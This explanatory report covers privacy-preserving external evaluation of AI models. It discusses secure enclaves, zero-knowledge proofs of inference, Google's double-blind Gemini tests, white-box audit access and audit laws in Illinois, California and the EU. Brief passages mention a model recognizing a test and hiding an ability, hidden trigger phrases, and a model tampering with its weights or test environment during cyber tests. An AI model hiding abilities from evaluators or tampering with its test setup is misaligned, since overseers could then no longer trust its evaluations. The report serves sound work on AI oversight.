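A user who gets a harmful answer can show the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Each session uses a new enclave, so nothing from one user's prompts carries over to the next session.

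The signature proves that the answer came from a model linked to the audit, but that model may not be the one that was tested. The protocol allows the full model to answer users even if only its quantized copy was run inside the audit enclave, in which case the benchmark score applies only to the copy.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes other ways a valid attestation can mislead. The same hardware can run an unaudited model in a second virtual machine, so an attestation protects the users who check it but doesn't show which model everyone else receives. An attestation also covers only what the designers chose to measure. When Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's private AI service, it stressed the danger of leaving out important settings. A developer might similarly change a model's hidden instructions without changing the hash of its weights.

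Finally, someone has to confirm that the published source code produces the measured software image. The surest way is to rebuild the image and compare the hashes, but Gloria Z notes that most software builds are not yet exactly reproducible.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which runs on ordinary processors without a GPU. They tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the MMLU exam; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which consists of real messages from chatbot users. For comparison, they ran the same model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

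| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

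The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 percent. It doubled the hourly price because Nitro needs a larger machine, part of which stays outside the enclave. Most of the remaining difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

By the paper's figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). The introduction and conclusion give this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the unprotected four-core machine with the GPU ($2.61 ÷ $0.12).

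The enclave did not cause the lower accuracy. The three processor setups ran the same 4-bit model, and with 500 questions their scores differ by no more than chance could explain. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's better result to its higher precision and longer context. The toxicity results provide little evidence about safety, because the enclave and the GPU differ by one reply in 500 and fewer than 2 percent of the prompts were attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

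At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would take about 63 days to process 10 million tokens and cost $580, while the GPU would take 14 hours and cost $12. If the questions are independent, an evaluator could rent 63 enclaves and finish in a day for the same $580. An agent's steps depend on each other, so extra enclaves would not speed up a single attempt. A 100-million-token attempt, which AISI allows on its cyber range, would take about 1.7 years in the enclave.

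### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on GPUs to cost as little as five times what ordinary inference costs, and wrote that the technology could not yet combine several GPUs. Newer hardware has made both statements out of date. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on Nvidia's B200 GPUs with encrypted links between them. The protection reduced throughput by 1.5 percent on four GPUs and by about 3 percent on eight.

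Eight B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. An auditor with such a machine could skip the quantization step and test most models in the form customers use.

The remaining overhead comes from communication rather than calculation. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a small job. Asad and Grunseid simulated a model that needs 181 such jobs for each step of text generation. Sending them one at a time made a protected step take 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one, but bundling them into a single submission cut the added time to 4 percent.

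Batching requests also reduces the slowdown. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an H100 test in which an enclave reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent with one. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200 with Llama-3.1-8B, the model Schnabl and colleagues used. The slowdown is therefore greatest for an evaluator watching a single agent.

If a protected GPU were as fast as the L40S and protection reduced its throughput by 3 percent, the 10-million-token job would take less than half an hour longer. Even if badly configured software reduced throughput by 40 percent, the job would take about 23 hours. For most audits, the slowdown is no longer a good reason to avoid using an enclave.

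### What attacks mean for trust

An attacker who can read an enclave's memory can steal the weights and the test questions. Stealing the key a chip uses to sign its attestations is worse, because the thief could sign any score for any model without running a test, or persuade a developer to encrypt its weights for a fake enclave. Gloria Z points out that the hardware makers could do the same, because they create and certify the keys.

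Schnabl and colleagues are too confident when they say that memory encryption denies physical attackers access to the data. They themselves cite BadRAM, a practical attack on enclave memory that researchers presented in May 2025. In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that known attacks have broken the privacy of the kind of enclave that companies use for private AI services, and that extracting keys is "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a government with the machine in its own building.

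Other attacks need no physical access. A program on the same machine may be able to infer secrets from side effects of the enclave's work, such as its timing or its use of shared parts of the processor. Hardware makers can fix many of these flaws, though some fixes slow the processor. Because an attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, users can refuse machines with known flaws. But an audit run before a flaw was discovered may need to be repeated, since it is hard to rule out that someone had already exploited the flaw.

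A developer that hosts the enclave has the physical access it would need to steal the test, and an evaluator that hosts it could try to steal the weights. A neutral host is safer, but on Nitro the host is Amazon, which also supplies the enclave hardware and signs its attestations, so both sides depend on one company for all three.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also raises the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model's weights and the test.

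These risks may be acceptable for an audit of a commercial product, where everyone involved has contracts and a reputation to protect, but they are much harder to accept for a treaty between rival states. Gloria Z thinks that most of the security flaws are fixable and that the hardest problem is the reliance on a few hardware makers for the keys.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware maker. A zero-knowledge proof is a file showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, ties the developer to one set of weights. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can then check the proof on an ordinary computer.

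South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluation results in 2024. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues dismissed the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. That was fair at the time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, is far faster than an earlier system, VerInf. It handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). This takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. At this speed, 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar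 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, a proof covers only the next token by default. One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. Proving the answers to 500 MMLU questions would take about 78 minutes on one H100 if each question filled all 1,024 tokens. The proofs would total 9.4 GB, and checking them would take about three hours on a single processor thread. Answers longer than one token need an optional check with a looser standard.

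Solberg's own system, also called Sable, proves every token of a reply, including any random sampling. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take 2.6 days and cost $156, about a quarter of what the 2025 enclave would cost for a model a quarter of the size. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

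The proofs in both systems also cover a modified version of the model. Rounding in ordinary GPU arithmetic can vary from run to run, so the designers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. As with the quantized copy in Attestable Audits, the score would apply to the deployed model only if the developer served the tested version.

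Proving only part of the computation takes less work but weakens the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a sample of a model's layers, and Song reports that proving 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B took 1,259 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks individual paths through the network. Its proofs take milliseconds to generate, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof with a 7-billion-parameter model, but each proof includes the weights along the path.

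FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, checks samples of the computation from the model exactly as the company serves it, without needing a whole-number version. But at its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also at an early stage. Its fullest test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer.

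A zero-knowledge proof lets people check which model answered without trusting a hardware maker, a cloud company or the developer's word. They still have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team formally verified FlashProve's protocol and a slow version of its checking program, but not the fast version meant for everyday use.

The proof doesn't hide the test, though. The developer's computer has to read each question to answer it, and anyone who checks the proof has to read it too, so an institute with secret questions about pathogens would reveal them. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to the last part of Attestable Audits, in which a user checks a reply to their own prompt. Proving every reply would take far too much GPU time, but a company could prove a random 1 percent of its replies with FlashProve using 72 to 94 percent more GPU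 time.

| Method | Model tested | Extra cost over an ordinary GPU | Hides weights | Hides questions from developer | Needs trust in a hardware maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 8 billion parameters | 48 times the price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enclave on four or eight B200 GPUs | 229 billion | 1.5 to 3.6% less throughput | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes | No | No |
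| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the running time | No | No | No |

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. An evaluator could encrypt its questions and send them to the developer, which would run its model on them and return encrypted answers that only the evaluator could read. The weights would stay with the developer, the questions would stay secret, and neither side would need to trust a hardware maker.

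This would protect both secrets, but it would not prove that the developer had used the right model. The evaluator would need a separate proof of that, which would add to the cost. Speed is the bigger obstacle, as Trail of Bits noted about Apple's servers, and Gloria Z reported in 2026 that researchers still consider enclaves more practical. For now, an evaluator with secret questions and a developer with secret weights have to trust a hardware maker, or one of them has to trust the other.

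## Google's double-blind tests of a Gemini model

On August 27, 2026, Google announced that two outside organizations had tested one of its Gemini models in secure enclaves, without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. Google calls this a double-blind evaluation. In an ordinary test of a closed model, the evaluator nearly always has to trust the company with its questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report on the tests, that as far as they know, no company has ever handed over a frontier model's weights to keep an outsider's benchmark secret.

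### Why evaluators' secrets get less protection

Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on outside testing had focused on protecting companies' secrets and neglected those of evaluators. Two earlier proposals used zero-knowledge proofs but let the company see the whole audit. A third let outsiders run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but only after the company had read and approved their code. A fourth offered evaluators deep access on the company's own servers, where the company could watch them work.

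They also point out that companies have more bargaining power than evaluators, because outside tests are voluntary and a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. A badly designed legal requirement could shift that power to evaluators and put companies' models at risk.

Evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognize the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model, so it would not need to detect the test. Even without seeing the questions, a company can game a test if it knows how the test is scored. For example, if only the share of harmful requests its filter catches will count, it can make the filter block almost everything.

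Secrecy also has drawbacks. The public cannot judge a hidden test, and evaluators lose the help of the company's staff, who often know best how to probe their own model. Anthropic said after one audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that companies could share more information about the model instead of learning about the test. Evaluators would then sometimes rediscover what the company already knew, which is a real drawback when they have only a few days with a model.

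### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, which later helped run the Gemini tests, first tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which involved no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

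A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and the data. Both organizations then read and approved the code, and the enclave ran it on the real files. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 percent of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Getting internal approval for the pilot could be a much bigger delay. The team had planned to look at how long that took each organization but reported no figure.

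The rehearsal did not solve the hardest problems. The evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which does not matter for a public model, but companies closely guard the architectures of their private models. A large model would also need many GPUs, and the timing of the messages between them might reveal how the model works. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

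### How the Gemini tests worked

The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Its founder is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, the association behind the MedPerf platform for hospitals. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

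Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Google Cloud. AVERI's test ran on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100.

An enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud company. In these tests, it also had to protect Google and the evaluator from each other. Protecting two users from each other is easy if both can read the whole program. For example, two millionaires can find out which of them is richer, without revealing how much they have, by agreeing on a short program that compares two numbers and outputs a name. A model test is harder because the code contains secrets. Google does not want to reveal how Gemini works, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores replies.

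OpenMined's PySyft software lets each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding arrays of numbers, and none that can send data over a network. The evaluator can then run Google's code without knowing what it calculates, because the code has no way to send the prompts out. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

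1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides check the enclave's attestation.
4. If necessary, they exchange fake versions of the model and the prompts, so that each can write code that works with the other's files.
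5. Each side uploads its real files and its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

The report suggests Google Colab for running each party's PySyft software. An evaluator that wants to hide its prompts from Google should use its own computer instead, because Colab runs on Google's servers.

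AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's replies and graded them, so they had much more information than an auditor in the Cambridge design, who receives only one overall score. This conflicts with a diagram in the technical report, which shows only aggregate results going to the evaluator.

The technical report does not give the number of prompts, the grading rules AVERI's staff applied, the running time or the cost of either test. It also gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how well Gemini did. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), refers readers to the report for its "methodology and findings", but the report's only finding is that the procedure worked. The report's figure for the enclave's slowdown, under 5 percent, comes from an Nvidia article.

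Computing was probably a minor expense. The Cambridge team paid $0.12 per 100,000 tokens to run an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary GPU. At that price, 1,000 replies of 500 tokens would cost 60 cents. Even if Gemini cost a hundred times as much to run, the bill would be $60. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main burden, much as they were in 2024.

### What Google still controlled

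According to the technical report, the cloud company and the hardware maker would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but in the Gemini tests the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. The tests also fell short of the report's design in other ways.

| Safeguard in the design | What happened in the Gemini tests |
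|---|---|
| Each side can inspect the other's code or confirm that hidden parts use only approved functions | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions |
| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and get the same hash | Google's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished version because building it requires private signing keys |
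| Each side checks the attestation without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and checked the attestation |
| The cloud company is separate from the two sides | Google owned both the cloud and the model |

All four gaps weaken the protection of the prompts without putting Google's weights at greater risk. The tests therefore had a milder form of the imbalance that Bucknall and colleagues had criticized.

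Trask and colleagues acknowledge the first three gaps. They judged that replacing all of Google's private code with open components would take too much engineering for this project, and AVERI accepted the arrangement after hearing about the problem. They also write that using Google's services to check the attestation requires more trust in Google, and they plan to return to these problems. But the announcement mentions none of these limits and says that Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' secrets stay private.

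There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and getting caught doing so would badly damage its reputation. But an evaluator that relies on this is trusting Google to behave well, as it would with a promise not to keep logs. The enclave is still better than a promise because it protects well against accidents, though less well against a company determined to cheat. With an ordinary API, prompts can end up in training data because someone forgot to turn off a log. To get prompts out of the enclave, someone at Google would probably have to tamper with the system or plant code on purpose.

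The 2024 rehearsal had the opposite weakness, because it ran on a cloud that belonged to neither side, but it had nothing secret to protect. A test with real secrets on a neutral cloud would be more convincing than either, though Google would have to put Gemini's encrypted weights on a competitor's machines.

### A small model and a hidden test

Google and OpenMined both describe the tests as the world's first of their kind, OpenMined in the title of *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. The claim is plausible if read narrowly. MedPerf had already run encrypted medical imaging models in Google's enclaves, and the Cambridge prototype had used an open-weight language model. The Gemini tests were new in combining a major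 company's secret language model with another organization's secret prompts.

Calling the model "frontier-class" is generous. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, 13 months before the announcement, and Google has since made versions 3.1 and 3.5, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Google does not publish the model's size, but the H100 in AVERI's test has 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each or 80 billion at 8 bits.

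The largest models need far more memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that enclaves were not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A server with eight B200s has only about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so these models would need several servers with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues name this setup as their next step. Linking servers would also raise the 2024 problem of messages between GPUs revealing details of the model.

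Keeping prompts secret solves the serious problem of leaked benchmark data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models, and a 2026 study that found leaks raised scores more for larger models. If the enclave keeps the prompts secret, MLCommons can reuse them.

But a test with secret prompts can still be poor. MLCommons warns that real users did not write AILuminate's prompts, and that results can vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading. AVERI avoided automatic grading errors by using human graders, though its results may not be comparable with AILuminate's published grades. More generally, a model may behave differently outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very hard to draw conclusions beyond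 the specific settings in which a model was tested.

A company can also mislead people without seeing the test prompts. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one company tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. Enclaves would not prevent this if the company chose which results to release. The technical report also does not describe a way for AVERI to check that it tested the same model that Google's customers use. The Cambridge design does this by comparing hashes. Bucknall and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to swap versions between a test and a release.

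Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make cyber tests of very capable models safer, because if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems doubtful, because they describe the enclave as measuring its software as it loads. A later change would not alter that measurement unless another program kept checking for changes.

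### Access to a model's internals

AVERI and Singapore's institute could study only Gemini's replies to their prompts. A model that recognizes a test may write safe replies while hiding an ability. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators should therefore have "de facto white-box access", which lets them run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters.

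Farrell works at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels that has since designed a way to provide such access in an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four kinds of information that this design would give evaluators.

| Information | What it is | What an evaluator could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers each layer produces as the model processes text | Signs that the model is making something up |
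| Steering | Changes that the evaluator makes to those numbers | Whether an internal concept really causes a behavior |
| Expert routing | Which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token | Whether dangerous requests use particular parts of the model |
| Input gradients | How strongly each part of the input affects the output | Secret trigger phrases, or reliance on race or gender |

For example, an evaluator could find a pattern of activations that appears when a model recognizes a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Tlaie and Farrell hope that such methods will reveal harmful abilities regardless of where the model is used, but they concede that the same model can behave very differently in different applications. An evaluator would still need to test the finished product.

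Internal information can give away the weights. One common kind of layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, and passes on the result:

*y* = *Wx*

Suppose *x* contains 8,000 numbers. An evaluator who copied *x* and *y* for 8,000 sufficiently different tokens, only about 6,000 words of text, could solve these equations for every weight in the table. Rounding errors and the more complicated steps between layers would make a whole model harder to reconstruct, but a company still has good reason to refuse unlimited copying. According to Bucknall and colleagues, someone can work out the width of a model's layers from just the probabilities of the next word.

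*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, therefore adds a standard interface and a control on outgoing data to the enclave. The interface gives the evaluator internal signals but not the raw parameters, and the control limits how much the evaluator could extract. The design has three versions, which differ in whom each side has to trust. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

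Limits on outgoing data work better for tests where the evaluator already knows what to measure. The enclave could then return a single two-byte number for each prompt. Ten thousand prompts would produce 20 kilobytes, far too little to reconstruct a model that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. An evaluator who is still exploring what to look for needs much more data. Someone also has to check what leaves the enclave, and if the company does the checking, it may learn what the evaluator was testing.

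### What looking inside costs

Pour Demain has tried part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs in an enclave. It read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AISI. The enclave slowed the model by 33.4 percent with vllm-lens running, compared with 6.7 percent in ordinary use.

The extra slowdown comes mainly from the processor having to send its instructions to the GPU separately, which slows an enclave more than anything else. The tool requires this because it cannot copy activations when the instructions are bundled. McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects using timings that seem to come from a different model, which they do not name.

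| How the model ran | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| With separate instructions | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| With separate instructions and vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

The percentages understate how much inspecting the model's internals slows it down. Compared with ordinary use, the model took 3.5 times as long with vllm-lens and 4.9 times as long with vllm-lens in an enclave. An evaluator who needs only a few thousand replies could accept the delay, but it would make a long agent test much more expensive. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate instructions only for the layers under study, but nobody had yet tried this.

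They work at Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. They report how fast the test ran, but not what it revealed about GLM-5.1. Anyone can download that model, so the test, like the rehearsal with GPT-2, had no company secrets to protect.

The model stays in the datacenter in all of these methods. An evaluator needs only an ordinary computer to prepare its prompts and read the results, so it can keep its secrets without owning any GPUs. But it still needs the company to load the model into the enclave, and Google could have refused both AVERI and Singapore.

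## Audit laws and evaluators inside AI companies

Google let outsiders test Gemini voluntarily. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other US state requires such audits. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, and the European Union has its own rules on outside evaluation.

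Each of these rules raises practical questions about who does the testing, how much access they get, whose machines they use, and who pays. The rules are much clearer about the auditor's formal independence than about machines or computing costs.

### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 8,000 Nvidia H100s could perform that many operations in a year at 40 percent of their peak speed.

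Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the company follows the act's rules on the framework and on related risk reports. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

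Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the act. The company can restrict note taking, forbid copying and require "on-premise review", which here means on the company's premises. An auditor under those conditions could not take test logs away to analyze on its own computers. To score the answers again with a judge model, it would have to run the judge on a machine the company allowed.

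The audit provisions do not mention computing power or running tests on a model. An auditor could probably meet the requirements by reading documents and interviewing staff.

An auditor who wants to test the model could argue that the section it checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot take over a simulated network. The documents might show that every attempt stopped at 10 million tokens, which AISI's results suggest is too few. Only a new test would show what the model could do with 100 million. Ten such attempts would cost only about $850 at AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but the auditor would have to persuade the company that access to the model was "reasonably necessary".

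The act makes testing before release slightly easier. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the company does not have to publish its release report then. When it does release the model, a large developer must summarize how much outside evaluators were involved, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement.

The company also controls what the public learns from the audit. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The audit provisions don't give auditors a right to publish their findings themselves.

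State officials may see no more of an audit report than the public does, because no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version (DLA Piper, 2026). Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for any company the audit rule covers. Rewind 93.5 also reports that lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, what audits contain and how company secrets are protected. A company that will have to undergo audits therefore influenced their terms. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows broad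 support for the bill, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

Federal rules could eventually replace part of this system. Illinois can let companies follow a federal law or guidance document instead if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. DLA Piper notes that independent audits are under consideration in Congress, including in a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act".

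### California's approved auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides for state approval of AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

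Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must create procedures for suspending auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Its working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will influence the standards its auditors must meet.

A voluntary audit can help a company defend itself if someone sues it over harm from its AI system. The fact that the company had an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

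SB 813 gives auditors no right of access to a model and does not specify where they should work or who should supply the computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes the approved organizations as able to test frontier models, but a company could refuse to let them. The law defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which may not involve testing a model.

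One of its independence criteria could still affect where tests run. The agency must consider whether an auditor has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor that can work only on the company's servers, with the company's computing credits, arguably depends on it operationally. If the agency took that view, it would rule out most serious tests of closed models, because those models usually run only on the company's servers. The agency will probably have to accept some dependence and limit how the company can exploit it, for example by forbidding the company to cut off access before a test ends.

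The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters summarizes a version in which the registry opens by January 1, 2029. From then on, anyone offering, selling or conducting a covered audit in the state would have to register and pay an annual fee. The public could report auditors for misconduct.

If AB 1405 uses the same definition of a covered audit as SB 813, much independent testing will fall outside it. A university could publish its own tests of a model without registering, and a hospital could test a model on its own patients.

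### Europe's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities and assess their risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do this. Hurel and colleagues explain that signatories promise to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safety measures, which outsiders need for realistic cyber tests.

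The promise is broader than anything in the Illinois or California laws, and "resources" should reasonably include computing power. But Hurel and colleagues note that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and that people disagree about what access is sufficient. A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it gave evaluators a month with an unfiltered model or a week with its public API.

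Article 92 of the act also lets the European Commission compel an evaluation of a general-purpose model, either doing it itself or appointing independent experts. Because the Commission decides who evaluates, a company can't choose a friendly evaluator. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, but a test through an ordinary API would still not be private.

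| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An auditor the company hires | A state-approved auditor, if the company hires one | An outside evaluator the company appoints |
| What access they get | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Not specified | "Sufficient" access, including to internals where appropriate |
| Whose machines they use | Not specified, but the company can keep documents on its premises | Not specified | Usually the company's, because it holds the weights |
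| Who pays | The company can pay the auditor, but the audit rules do not mention computing | The company can pay the auditor, but the law does not mention computing | The company promises "sufficient" resources |

### Levels of access

In a paper that Google supported, Hurel and colleagues try to make words like "sufficient" more precise. They adopt Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access and list what an evaluator would get at each.

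| Level | Access to the model | Information | Access to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Basic documentation | None |
| Grey-box | See next-word probabilities and raw reasoning, and retrain the model on new data | System prompts, test results and details of training | Settings of the servers that run the model |
| White-box | Read and change the weights and internal signals | Training data, threat models and design documents | Full access, including hardware and network details |

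In these levels, access to the model and access to information are assumed to increase together, but under the Illinois law they may not. The law's auditors could read confidential safety documents that most evaluators never see, yet never send the model a prompt. In some of its cyber tests, by contrast, AISI could run a model without its outer safeguards but could not inspect how the company made its decisions. Both kinds of access matter, because a good safety process can still produce a dangerous model, and a model can do well on a test even if the process behind it was careless.

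The paper also rates the security risk of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could alter the model's behavior for everyone. Sending prompts is among the least dangerous, though someone could still use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

Access to the computing infrastructure carries a high risk of stolen login details and of continued use after the access should have ended. Hurel and colleagues consider this kind of access the hardest to detect and revoke. An evaluator can avoid much of the risk by running tests on the company's machines without administrator rights.

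The ratings come from consultations with 39 experts, including three online workshops. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical, and few of their examples involve outside evaluators. One of the closest is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which happened after Meta had shared it with approved outside researchers. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what a company should protect, but they don't show how often evaluators cause leaks.

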